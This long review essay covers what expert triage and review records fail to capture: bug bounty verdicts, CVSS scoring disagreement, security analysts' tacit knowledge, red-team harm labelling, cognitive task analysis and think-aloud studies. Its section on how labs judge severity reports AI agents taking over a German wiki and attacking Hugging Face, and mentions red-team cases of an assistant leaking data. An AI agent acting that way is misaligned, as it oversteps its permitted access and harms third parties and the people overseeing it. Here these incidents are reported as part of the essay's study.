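*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, had to trace each duplicate report to the original to tell whether it was valid. It also kept duplicates of some Firefox reports coded "works for me" or "incomplete", because a version of the browser did include a fix for the problem. A learner that treated those codes as rejections would learn to dismiss real flaws.

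The balance ticket answers the first of the five questions, what the expert examined, better than a silent code approval does, because the transcript shows the failure. But the ticket may not identify the system or show how often the triager reran the conversation, which matters because a language model can respond differently each time. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and incidents in *FLARE-AI*. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, and how and where the reporter accessed it. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text. If a triager then fails to reproduce a leak, a learner can't tell whether the report was wrong or the triager tested a different version.

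The other answers are mostly missing. The triager may have wondered whether the assistant had made up the balance, but the ticket will include this only if someone raised it in a comment. A rating of "High" could reflect the type of data, the number of customers at risk or how easily the failure happens, and it doesn't show how sure the triager was. A fix is some evidence that an accepted report was right, but a wrong rejection may look correct for years, until someone reports the flaw again or exploits it.

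### Rejected and duplicate reports

To learn where the threshold lies, a model needs cases from both sides of it, such as a leaked balance that the company treated as serious and a leaked first name that it didn't. The rejected cases usually come with the least explanation. Engineers need details to fix a flaw, but a triager can close a rejected report with just a code. The reasoning behind a duplicate, if anyone wrote it down, is in another ticket that may be private.

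Public tickets also include few rejections. Only 14% of the tickets Zheng and colleagues studied were invalid, whereas Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) report in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that most submissions to Google's programmes do not lead to a confirmed product bug. The two sources cover different organisations, but the gap suggests that a learner trained on public tickets would expect far too many reports to be valid.

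Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to classify tickets as valid or invalid. It was right 82% of the time, below the 86% it would have scored by accepting every ticket, and it caught only 28% of the invalid ones. A small model trained on about 8,000 of the verdicts caught 43% of the invalid tickets and was right 88% of the time, only two percentage points better than accepting everything.

Reasons for rejection seemed to help much more. For one type of flaw, information disclosure, the researchers sorted the rejections into categories such as "intended behaviour" and "no security impact". They then gave GPT-5 up to three similar past reports, including the category and its description for any that had been rejected. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, though about four in ten of the reports it rejected were valid. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 with the same past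 reports but without the reasons, so some of the gain may have come from seeing similar cases.

Verdicts can also reflect who sent the report. Among 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes, the reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of pairs and the worse one in 25%. This gap may be bias, but HackerOne raises a reporter's reputation when a report succeeds, so the score partly measures past outcomes. Similar wording can also hide real differences between two companies' systems.

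### Scoring the same flaw twice

Most software triagers rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the assessor answers eight questions, such as whether an attack needs a victim to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The answers resemble a record of reasoning steps, and they would be very useful to a learner if assessors answered consistently.

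Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* with 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each person scored four flaws from a set of eight, which was chosen partly because experts considered some of the questions difficult. One question, called Scope, asks whether the damage can spread beyond the vulnerable component. The researchers examined the Scope answers for five flaws, and people split roughly 60 to 40 on each. For a flaw that affects anyone who opens a compromised web page, 58% said an attack needs action by the victim. Agreement on that question was 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference.

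Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, mixed with two new ones. Of these participants, 68% put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band, such as "high" instead of "medium". Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. A model that perfectly copied everyone's first ratings would have matched 57% of their second ones.

More data would average out some of this, but the steady split over Scope suggests that people read the definition in two ways, and more scores would only measure that split more precisely. The participants' comments were more useful. One explained that, for the web page flaw, visiting the page already counts as an action by the victim. The official examples support that reading, but about 30% of participants had never consulted the documentation. Another participant admitted choosing an answer arbitrarily to force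 a low score, so in that case the recorded steps were chosen to fit the verdict.

The survey gave people only short descriptions of flaws. Assessors normally know more, but their scores differ too. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared scores in the US National Vulnerability Database with those from the software companies and other bodies that register flaws. The two scores conflicted in about 61% of 43,997 cases. The researchers also found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, and Microsoft had given different ratings within 75 of these groups.

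Some differences were justified. A company may score a flaw lower because its product has a protective setting on by default, which the database's analysts might not know. Zhang and colleagues also found that some organisations explain unusual ratings, for instance when an attack is hard to carry out, but leave ordinary ones unexplained, as with silent approvals in code review.

They also retrained an existing model that predicts the eight answers from a flaw's description. Its accuracy on the question about the victim's actions fell by about 40% on one organisation's cases. A learner can therefore pick up one organisation's conventions and mistake them for severity. Disagreement with the national database appears to have fallen since 2025, possibly because descriptions have become longer. But that comparison counts a missing database score as agreement, so measured disagreement could also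 fall if the database scored fewer flaws.

### What security analysts don't write down

Security operations centres, which watch an organisation's networks for signs of attack, triage automatic alerts in a similar way. *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers*, based on anthropological fieldwork, reports that the centres' working knowledge passes from person to person and is not written down. Cho, Happa and Creese (2020), in *Capturing Tacit Knowledge in Security Operation Centers*, interviewed ten mid-level and senior analysts and gave them imaginary incidents to handle. They argue that analysts find it harder to explain, or even recognise, their expertise as they gain experience.

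Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe 14 months of fieldwork at a university centre, where two doctoral students worked as analysts. The students saw colleagues reach the same conclusion by different routes. Some looked up every outside address first, while others identified the affected computer and stopped as soon as they found an innocent explanation. Their reports also differed in how much ruled-out evidence they kept. A learner might read the same explanation in two reports without knowing that only one analyst had checked the alternatives.

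Much of what these analysts knew concerned the organisation's own systems, users and recurring alerts. If an analyst dismisses an alert because a certain server always makes a backup at that hour, the record omits that reason, though anyone could have written it down. It is harder to record why one alert out of a hundred looked odd. Studies often call both tacit knowledge, but a better log would capture only the first.

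Logs of analysts' actions have a similar limit. *'Give Me Structure'* (Kersten, Mulders and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier system that learned from recorded searches and filters. It performed well, but the recordings did not show why an analyst ran a search or what it revealed. Kersten and colleagues worked with senior analysts to write out a four-stage process for investigating alerts. Ten junior analysts then assessed 80 alerts each, with or without the process, and those who used it were 2.5 times more likely to be accurate. However, an analyst at the same centre had set the correct answers, so some of the gain may reflect closer agreement with the centre's senior staff.

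Banstola and colleagues' students also built an AI agent that gathered evidence and drafted reports. Analysts could rewrite its instructions, including the order of checks and when to abandon a lead, and several saved their own versions. Those instructions are a rare written record of how individual analysts work. But analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90% of the cases where they ran it, so the centre's newer reports partly reflect how the agent works.

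### Disagreement over harmful outputs

AI red teams have no standard equivalent of CVSS, and their reviewers often have to judge whether text is harmful. In an early study by Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), three people reviewed each transcript and rated the red teamer's success on a five-point scale. Reviewers could share further thoughts in an optional survey.

Agreement among such reviewers varies widely. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), people relabeled 400 items from a well-known safety dataset. They marked 170 items harmful, close to the original 162, but many individual labels changed, and agreement on individual items was only 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated each response and reached about 0.80 on a comparable measure.

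Part of the disagreement comes from using different criteria for success. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied several automatic judges to the same 520 outputs and got different success rates. One judge checked only whether the model had refused, another whether it had done what the request asked, and a third whether the text was unsafe. If the payments assistant agrees to reveal a balance but invents the figure, it has complied with the request without leaking anything. A "success" label alone doesn't show which criterion the reviewer used.

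Stated reasons explain some disagreements better than others. In *Code Red!* (2025), three people labelled 1,000 responses to programming requests, and the paper traces many of their disagreements to how helpful an answer must be before it stops counting as a refusal. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) sorted disagreements about one model's outputs into four kinds. Three concerned boundaries between categories, such as the one between a partial answer and a failure to answer, and clearer definitions might settle many of those. The researchers discovered the fourth kind, disagreement about what counts as harmful, by talking to the annotators, not from the documentation.

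Reviewers may also lack the knowledge to give a good reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that prompts with the same dangerous meaning but different wording sometimes received harm ratings 100 points apart. It argues that people were reacting to the wording, and that someone without training in a field like nuclear engineering may have no settled view of how harmful a technical answer is. If asked for a rationale, that person could confidently explain a score that was arbitrary.

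Taking a majority vote hides disagreement between reviewers. *STAR* (2024) warns that it can also discard the judgments of people who recognise a harm that others miss. Keeping every reviewer's label at least preserves the disagreement and lets a learner model each reviewer separately.

### How laboratories decide what is severe

AI companies' published reports describe many failures but give little detail on how anyone ranked them. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's database from 2026, contains 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its models, three from an OpenAI blog post and two that companies shared anonymously. Its compilers graded the severity of each incident themselves, which they found difficult when the public material was very limited. Even if their grades are sensible, a learner trained on them would be copying outsiders who had less information than the companies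 did.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the top of the company's scale, "severe harm", as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It adds that the company's safeguards also cover many lesser harms. This definition would not help a triager decide whether the leaked balance was "medium" or "high". According to its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm in three areas, including cyberattacks and loss of control, but these estimates concern broad risks, not individual tickets.

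Companies also decide which incidents to disclose. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and made more than 15,000 edits. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had not disclosed this because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". In effect, OpenAI had closed the incident as a duplicate, and the public could not check how similar it was. OpenAI also said it was time to define standards for sharing such incidents. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident doesn't fit neatly into any of the European Union's reporting categories, and that reports under those rules go to the authorities, not the public.

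More detailed accounts exist for the most serious cases. For example, OpenAI and two independent firms published technical reports on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). But a learner trained only on major incidents would get little practice with cases near the threshold, where most triage decisions are difficult.

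### Why records stay private

A good red-team ticket explains how to make a system fail, so publishing it before the fix could help an attacker. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, surveyed open-source maintainers and found that private disclosure was one of the two benefits they valued most in bug bounty programmes. *How do information security workers use host data?* (2018) notes that security analysts don't discuss details with outsiders by default.

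Competition is another reason. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with rivals, even when the same flaw might affect several companies' models. The law sometimes prevents a company from keeping the evidence. If a model has produced child sexual abuse material, even possessing the output may be illegal, so the ticket can't include what the triager judged.

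A company can still train an overseer on its own private tickets. But outsiders can't check what that overseer learned, and a smaller developer may have too few tickets to train one.

### When the policy changes

Suppose the payments company used to close reports of leaked first names as "informative", but now treats them as serious. Its archive contains 900 old rejections and 100 recent acceptances. A learner that doesn't know the dates will give a new report a 90% chance of rejection, even though it should be accepted, and adding more old tickets will raise that estimate further.

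Real policies change in much the same way. Ayala and colleagues describe how huntr, a bug bounty platform that once covered any project on the code-hosting site GitHub, restricted itself to AI and machine learning projects in late 2023. The same flaw could therefore be in scope in 2022 and out of scope in 2024. In July 2024, Google roughly tripled the rewards for its top tier of bugs, so a learner that measured severity by payment would rate those bugs as far more dangerous than before. CVSS version 4 splits one of the old questions in two. Standards can also change within a single research project. In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, the annotators received written guidelines only after they had labelled part of the data.

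Recording the policy in force at the time of each verdict would let a learner separate a change in the rules from a change in the facts. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5 each company's list of eligible systems, its accuracy on information disclosure reports fell from 78% to 70%. They attribute the drop to the lists being too general, but a list that had changed since the verdict could also mislead a model.

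The company can also ask triagers to rejudge old cases under the new policy. That works for the leaked first names if the tickets still contain the transcripts. If the company kept only the closing codes, nobody can tell which old rejections would now be serious.

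## What experts leave out when they explain, and what interviews recover

A company that kept only its triagers' closing codes can still ask the triagers how they decide, and it can ask code reviewers and safety assessors too. But experts leave out a lot when they describe their work, and some of the reasons they give are wrong.

### Why experts skip steps

Practice removes some steps from awareness. Frerejean, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2023), in *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education*, describe how repetition links a specific situation to a specific action, as an if–then rule in memory. Each use makes the rule quicker and easier to apply. A new code reviewer might think that a transfer function needs to check the amount, notice that the new lines don't, and decide to check the caller. After several hundred similar changes, the reviewer sees the lines and opens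 the caller without thinking through those steps, and so can't report them.

This happens to the parts of a task that recur in the same form. Frerejean and colleagues distinguish these from parts that differ each time, such as reasoning about an unusual patient, which still take deliberate thought. Code review probably contains both. A reviewer may choose which file to open without thinking, but has to work out deliberately whether a strange caller is safe.

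Experts also skip steps they could easily state, because the steps seem too obvious to mention. People often call this the expert blind spot, after a 2003 study of trainee teachers by Nathan and Petrosino. The reviewer of the money-transfer change knows that a negative transfer could take money from the wrong account, but might never think to say so. A follow-up question would recover that step. An automatic step is harder to recover, because the expert may have to infer it from their own actions.

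### Where the 70% figure comes from

Yates, Feldon and Clark state as a general rule in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills* that experts omit about 70% of their decisions when they describe a complex task. Medical educators often repeat the figure, but the original studies are small. Three of them are Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues' *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Clark, Pugh and colleagues' *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), and a second study by Sullivan's group, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations of experts* (2014). Each compared surgeons' own descriptions with a fuller list produced by cognitive task analysis, a structured interview method.

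| Study | Task | Who described it | Source of the full list | Decisions omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Colonoscopy (examining the bowel with a camera) | 3 surgeons | Interviews with the same 3 | 57% to 75% |
| 2012 | Placing a temporary tube in a damaged thigh artery | 9 surgeons | Apparently an interview with 1 other, approved by an 11th surgeon | Nearly 70% |
| 2014 | Opening an emergency airway through the neck | 3 surgeons | Interviews with 3 others | 73% |

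In the 2008 study, the three surgeons, who all had a reputation as outstanding teachers, explained a colonoscopy to trainees while performing it, with instructions to be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then went through the video with each of them, and their answers became a list of 26 steps and 16 decisions, such as how hard one can push without causing harm. But the researchers filmed each surgeon only once, so some of the decisions, such as which tool to use on a growth, may not have come up during the filmed procedure.

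Clark and colleagues picked one of ten trauma surgeons at random for the full interview. Four of the others described the procedure from memory, and five described it with instruments and visual aids available. If the full list did come from that one interview, the interview was bound to look the most complete, and a surgeon who did the operation differently would have lost marks for it.

The 2014 list was more independent because it came from surgeons who had not done the teaching, but it contained only five decisions, so the 73% represents 11 omissions out of 15 opportunities. When an interviewer prompted the surgeons who had taught, they described 66% of all the steps, up from 44%.

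These surgeons were teaching procedures with a fairly fixed sequence, sometimes while their hands were busy, so the 70% is not an estimate for code reviewers or safety assessors. Reviewers have more time to think, and fewer of their steps recur in the same form. But the surgeons were trying to explain everything, while someone who writes a review comment is usually just trying to get a change fixed. We can reasonably expect large omissions in review work too, but we can't put a number on them.

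A closer comparison is the diagnosis of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in newborn babies. *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation* (Zehnder, Law and Schmölzer, 2019) describes interviews that Crandall and colleagues held with expert nurses. Of the cues the nurses used to diagnose early sepsis correctly, 36% did not appear in the medical literature or in training materials. The missing cues included poor muscle tone and what the nurses called "sick eyes". The figure measures gaps in those written sources, not in what the nurses would have explained unaided. But it shows that experts can base a judgment on cues nobody has written down, and that interviews can recover some of them.

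### When the stated reason is a guess

An expert may also give a sincere reason that had little to do with the decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, they choose a plausible cause from their general beliefs about what influences people. The answer is right when those beliefs happen to fit the case.

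Their strongest evidence is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, which compared people's reasons with other people's guesses. In it, 128 students read a woman's application for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. Each student judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was, then said how much each detail had influenced those judgments. The researchers measured the real influence by comparing the judgments of students who had read different versions.

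For every quality except intelligence, the students' accounts had almost no relation to what had actually influenced them. But their accounts closely matched the guesses of people who had never read the application and had only heard what the details were. Both groups were accurate about intelligence. If the students had been observing their own thinking, they should have been more accurate than the people guessing.

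Smith and Miller (1978) replied in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* that the test was unfair. It measured influence as a difference between groups, but each student read only one version and so couldn't compare their judgment with the one they would have made without the spilled coffee. Smith and Miller argued that researchers should ask when people can report their thinking accurately, not whether they can. Ericsson and Simon (1980) partly answered this question in *Verbal Reports as Data*, arguing that people report what is currently on their mind more reliably than why they did something earlier.

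Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about what they paid attention to, so some questions get more reliable answers than others. Suppose the money-transfer reviewer is easier on authors they trust, without realising it. If asked why they approved the change, they might sincerely answer that the caller checks the amount, although they would have approved it anyway. They would probably be right about which files they opened, and the company could check that answer against a log.

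### How cognitive task analysis works

Zehnder and colleagues report that researchers have described more than 100 forms of cognitive task analysis. Many of the examples come from surgery, but the method also works for skills that aren't manual. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) found 80 studies that used it to understand how clinicians make decisions. A company could apply it to code review in five steps.

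1. Choose the cases. The interviewer first learns enough about the work to follow the answers, then picks cases that required skill. One common form, the critical decision method, asks about an incident that was out of the ordinary. The money-transfer change is a good choice because a beginner would probably have rejected it.

2. Walk through the decisions. The reviewer goes through the case in order and identifies each point at which they could have done something else. Sullivan and colleagues used videos to help the surgeons do this, and a company could use a log of the files the reviewer opened.

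3. Ask about cues and alternatives. At each point, the interviewer asks what the reviewer noticed, what else they considered and what would have changed their mind. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* also has interviewers ask for examples of poor performance and errors. The reviewer might reveal here that a single caller without a check would have been enough to reject the change.

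4. Compare several experts. Sullivan and colleagues cite research from other fields that suggests using two to five, while the EAES-SAGES framework typically uses more than 15. Bhattacharyya, Sugand and colleagues (2018), in *Trauma simulation training*, combined the accounts of three surgeons with a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts comment on a shared document over several rounds until they agree.

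5. Test the result on novices. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave their description of an operation on the thigh bone to 11 medical students and a standard manual to 11 others, then assessed both groups.

The last step matters because agreement between experts is weak evidence that their account is accurate. In the job application experiment, the students and the people who guessed agreed because they held the same beliefs about what sways people. Ten code reviewers could likewise share a mistaken theory of how they review. If novices make better decisions with the experts' account than without it, the account is useful, even if it doesn't describe how the experts think.

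The company can also test what reviewers say in interviews against an archive of their verdicts. If the interviews correctly settle five of the ten yes-or-no choices in the earlier example, only 32 of the 1,024 candidate rules remain, and 646 verdicts are enough instead of 993. But if the interviews settle one choice wrongly, the reviewers' true rule is no longer among the candidates. With enough verdicts, the company may then find that no remaining rule fits them all, which would be a reason to doubt what the reviewers said.

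The method is slow. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that trained analysts need 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of focused expertise, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. The EAES-SAGES framework allows three to six months. A company could not spend this long on every review, but it wouldn't need to, because a rule about when to open the calling code applies to thousands of later changes.

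### What trainees gain from it

*Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery* (Edwards, Coombs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies with 327 participants. Surgical trainees taught with material based on cognitive task analysis did much better than those with conventional training. The difference was 1.36 standard deviations on tests of knowledge (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05) and 2.06 on technical performance (1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught with this material would know more than about 91% of conventionally taught trainees and perform better than about 98%.

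Those effects are remarkably large, but each comes from only four trials. The trials' results also varied considerably, and Edwards and colleagues had some concerns about bias. An earlier meta-analysis, which Zehnder and colleagues cite, estimated the benefit of such teaching at 0.87 standard deviations, which is still large but may be a more reliable estimate.

Two trials that tested technical performance only in medical students found no significant improvement. Edwards and colleagues suggest that learners need some grounding in surgery before they can use an expert's decision points. A model that can already program may be more like the trainees than like the students, but we can't tell from these trials.

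More careful lesson design could also explain the gains, since teachers who take the trouble to interview experts may also take more care over their lessons. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, tried to separate the effect of lesson design from that of the specific content the interviews brought out, and attributed more of the benefit to the content.

### The BC Protocol

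*BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, May 2026) adapted this kind of interview to produce reasoning traces for training language models. A domain expert and an interviewer discuss one of the expert's decisions aloud. The interviewer listens for missing steps and asks about them, sometimes by changing an assumption that the expert hasn't mentioned. With the money-transfer reviewer, the interviewer might ask what would have happened if a second program also called the function.

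Zou and Xu provide no interview script and think choosing the right interviewer matters more. Ideally, the interviewer knows enough to follow the expert but not so much that they share the expert's assumptions. The interviewer also decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the answer felt obvious. If the interviewer goes on too long, the expert may start inventing reasons. Afterwards, someone transcribes the recording, cuts small talk and most of the questions, and turns the rest into continuous reasoning that keeps the expert's hesitations and corrections.

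Zou and Xu compared two sets of 20 traces of an expert's judgments about detective and mystery fiction. One set came from interviews, and the expert wrote the other alone on the same topics. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated each trace from 1 to 5 without being told how it was made.

| Quality rated | Interview | Written alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
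| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Use of "what if" alternatives | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The naturalness result is striking, but the judges were told to look for hesitation, trial and error, and self-correction. Transcribed speech is full of these and edited writing has few, so the expert might have scored nearly as well by talking alone into a recorder, which the experiment did not test.

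The interviews made no difference to the rating for unstated premises, which is the rating most relevant to omissions. Zou and Xu suggest that the judges may have given the written traces credit for technical terms that only hinted at a premise. They also note that the interviewer had no special training in this kind of questioning. Either could explain the result, but the experiment provides no good evidence that the interviews recovered more of what the expert had left out. It also involved only one interviewer and one expert, Bo Zou and Chao Xu themselves.

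They did not train a model in that paper, but in a companion paper, *Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026), they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 100 traces from the interviews. They tested it on 20 pairs of options for how a story might continue, and measured how strongly the context led it to favour the better option. The average score rose from 14.4 to 23.9, but the model did not improve on 20 similar pairs about factual matters.

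This is weak evidence of a benefit. Zou and Xu tested seven versions of the model from different stages of training and chose the one with the best statistical result on those same 20 story pairs. Only two of the seven reached the usual threshold for significance, and neither would have reached it after a standard correction for testing seven versions. The trained model also assigned lower probabilities than the original model did to the real continuations of published stories.

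Zou and Xu also found that small models trained on these traces tended to write in interview form even when asked for ordinary prose. An overseer with that habit might sound as if it were thinking a case through when it had only learned the style. To find out whether the interviews themselves help, researchers would need to train a second model on traces the expert wrote alone. Although their training run took less than six minutes, Zou and Xu did not do this.

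## Think-aloud protocols and reports given afterwards

Zou and Xu interviewed the expert after the decision had been made. Psychologists call an account given after a task a retrospective report. A company can also ask reviewers to say what they are thinking while they work and record them, which produces a transcript called a think-aloud protocol. Either method could capture some of a reviewer's reasoning even when the reviewer approves the work without comment.

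### What people can say without changing their thinking

The standard theory comes from Ericsson and Simon's 1980 paper. In their model, short-term memory holds whatever a person is attending to, about four familiar items at a time, and the person can say those items aloud. Some of them also enter long-term memory, where the person may be able to recall them later, and the rest are soon lost.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report intermediate results such as 315 (7 × 45), because they have to hold them in memory. Adding 3 and 4 gives them no steps to report, because they just remember the answer. People also don't report steps that practice has made automatic. The money-transfer reviewer might say, "No check on the amount. Who calls this? Fine, they check it there." If the decision to look at the caller had become automatic, the transcript would show that the reviewer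 looked but not why.

Saying thoughts that are already in words should not affect the task. Pictures and other wordless thoughts take time to put into words, which may slow people down. In a 1973 experiment by Karpf that Ericsson and Simon cite, people who thought aloud about visual patterns solved about as many problems as people who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

Asking people to explain themselves differs from asking them to think aloud, because they have to work out reasons they might not otherwise have thought about. In 1962, Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Those who had to give a reason for every move needed fewer moves, and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey found in 1971 that stating the reasons silently also reduced the number of moves, so the benefit came from looking for reasons rather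 than from speaking.

Ericsson and Simon also observe that protocols generally don't contain reasons unless the instructions ask for them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train an overseer, since the reason for the verdict is one of the main things missing from the archive. A company could ask its reviewers for reasons anyway, and doing so might even improve their reviews and make them better examples to learn from. But the company couldn't assume that those reviewers had the same reasons for the verdicts they had given silently.

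### Running a session

Think-aloud instructions are simple. In *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension*, researchers asked programmers to say everything that passed through their minds, including when they were confused or looking for something, and to announce each switch from one file to another. If they stayed silent for more than 20 seconds, the experimenter asked, "What are you thinking?" Most think-aloud sessions start with practice on an easy task, and someone later transcribes the recording and labels each part of it.

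Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues kept close to this method with their ten code reviewers. In hour-long video calls, the interviewer spoke mainly to keep the reviewer talking and saved other questions for the end. The calls showed how each review naturally unfolded, but the researchers did not learn the reasoning behind individual comments.

In *Code Review as Decision-Making*, Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025) used a less strict method. Gullstrand Heander worked in the same office as ten developers for several weeks and sat beside them during 34 reviews. The researchers told the developers to treat her as a new colleague and explain how they worked, and she asked questions along the way. This probably led the developers to give more reasons, but by Ericsson and Simon's account it may also have changed the reviews.

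### Tests of whether talking changes the work

Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies in 2011. They found, according to Double and Birney's *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (2019), that plain thinking aloud had no effect on performance, while instructions to explain one's thoughts improved it. The theory predicts this, though Ericsson helped to write both the theory and the 2011 analysis. Double and Birney also describe an exception, in which older adults who thought aloud gained an average of 11 IQ points on Raven's matrices, a test of visual patterns, but younger adults did not gain.

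Changes in opposite directions can average out to no effect. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) had 24 students do four kinds of problem. For each kind, six students thought aloud and six others worked silently.

| Task | Change in accuracy from thinking aloud | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two gambles | 20 points higher | 22% longer |
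| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 points lower | 7% longer |
| Anagrams | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Raven's matrices | No significant change | 7% longer |

The two 7% increases in time were not statistically significant. Thinking aloud made no significant difference to average accuracy across the four tasks either, although it clearly affected two of them.

Ericsson and Simon's theory implies that thinking aloud was likely to change performance on the matrices but not on the gambles. The results were the opposite. In the gambling task, students had to compare options such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. The second is worth slightly more on average ($2.32 against $2.21), but working that out takes tedious multiplication. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have taken fewer shortcuts when someone was listening. In the addition task, speaking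 may have interfered with remembering partial sums. The researchers offer both explanations as speculation, and with six students in each group, the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

Being watched while thinking aloud might make a code reviewer more thorough, but a reviewer who is tracing an amount through five functions might lose track while talking. Russo and colleagues recommend checking each new task against a group that works silently. A company could plant the same bugs in changes for both groups, then compare how many each group finds and how long it takes.

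### What people forget and what they make up

Some of Russo and colleagues' students worked silently and described their thinking immediately after each problem. Those who had only their answer in front of them made 25% to 74% fewer statements, depending on the task, than those who had thought aloud. In the addition task, they made 82% fewer statements about early steps but only 30% fewer about final ones. A code reviewer might similarly remember deciding that the caller was safe but forget two other files they had ruled out first.

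Students who could see the problem again had the opposite difficulty. In the addition task, they made an average of 13.3 statements, while students who had thought aloud made 10.1. Some probably worked out the sum again and reported the new calculation as the old one. Across the four tasks, Russo and colleagues found substantial forgetting or fabrication. Their comparison was imperfect because they judged these reports against what other students had said aloud, and speaking had itself changed accuracy on two of the tasks.

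The same thing could easily happen in code review. A reviewer who is asked about an approval an hour later, with the code on the screen, may notice the caller's check for the first time and sincerely remember having seen it during the review. A log of opened files would reveal the error if the reviewer had never opened the caller.

The wording of the question matters too. Ericsson and Simon point out that "yes" is weak evidence when the question supplies the answer, as in "Did you check the caller?" A reviewer who mentions the caller unprompted is more likely to be reporting a real memory. Questions about how someone generally works are even riskier, because people can answer from their beliefs about how the job ought to be done, as Nisbett and Wilson described.

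Replays are one way to help people remember. *I see an IC* (2024), which compares reporting methods for people who reverse-engineer computer chips, notes that showing people their own eye movements produces fuller reports but distracts some of them. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, replays produced reports about as long as those from thinking aloud. But the instructions also asked students to explain why they had looked where they did, which can lead people to invent a theory, so the reports may have been long without being accurate.

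### PersonaJudge

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such reports help a language model predict one person's judgments. Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies and chose the more helpful one, or the more harmless one, or "neutral". Each annotator judged 100 pairs for one or both qualities, for a total of 4,200 judgments. Software logged their clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. Annotators then watched a replay of their session and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each reply and how they had decided.

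The researchers then showed a model between one and eight of an annotator's past cases and asked it to predict that annotator's answer to a new one. They varied what accompanied each past case and averaged the results over four models and four different numbers of past cases.

| Information in each past case | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 48.9% | 50.1% |
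| Verdict and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Verdict and spoken report | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All three | 46.9% | 51.0% |

With no past cases, the models averaged 45.2% on harmlessness and 49.6% on helpfulness. Adding reports to the verdicts improved results by 1.6 percentage points on harmlessness and 3.6 points on helpfulness, and only the gain on helpfulness was statistically significant.

The most accurate setup on harmlessness used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and eight past cases with reports. It was right 58.1% of the time, 9.9 points more than the same model without past cases. But He and colleagues tried 64 setups for each quality. After they corrected for this, only three setups on harmlessness and none on helpfulness differed significantly from the same model without past cases.

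A much simpler method, which predicts that each annotator will always give their most frequent answer, did about as well as the models. Averaged over all 64 setups, the models were 1.9 points less accurate than this method on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. These averages include the setups with logs, so setups with reports alone might compare better.

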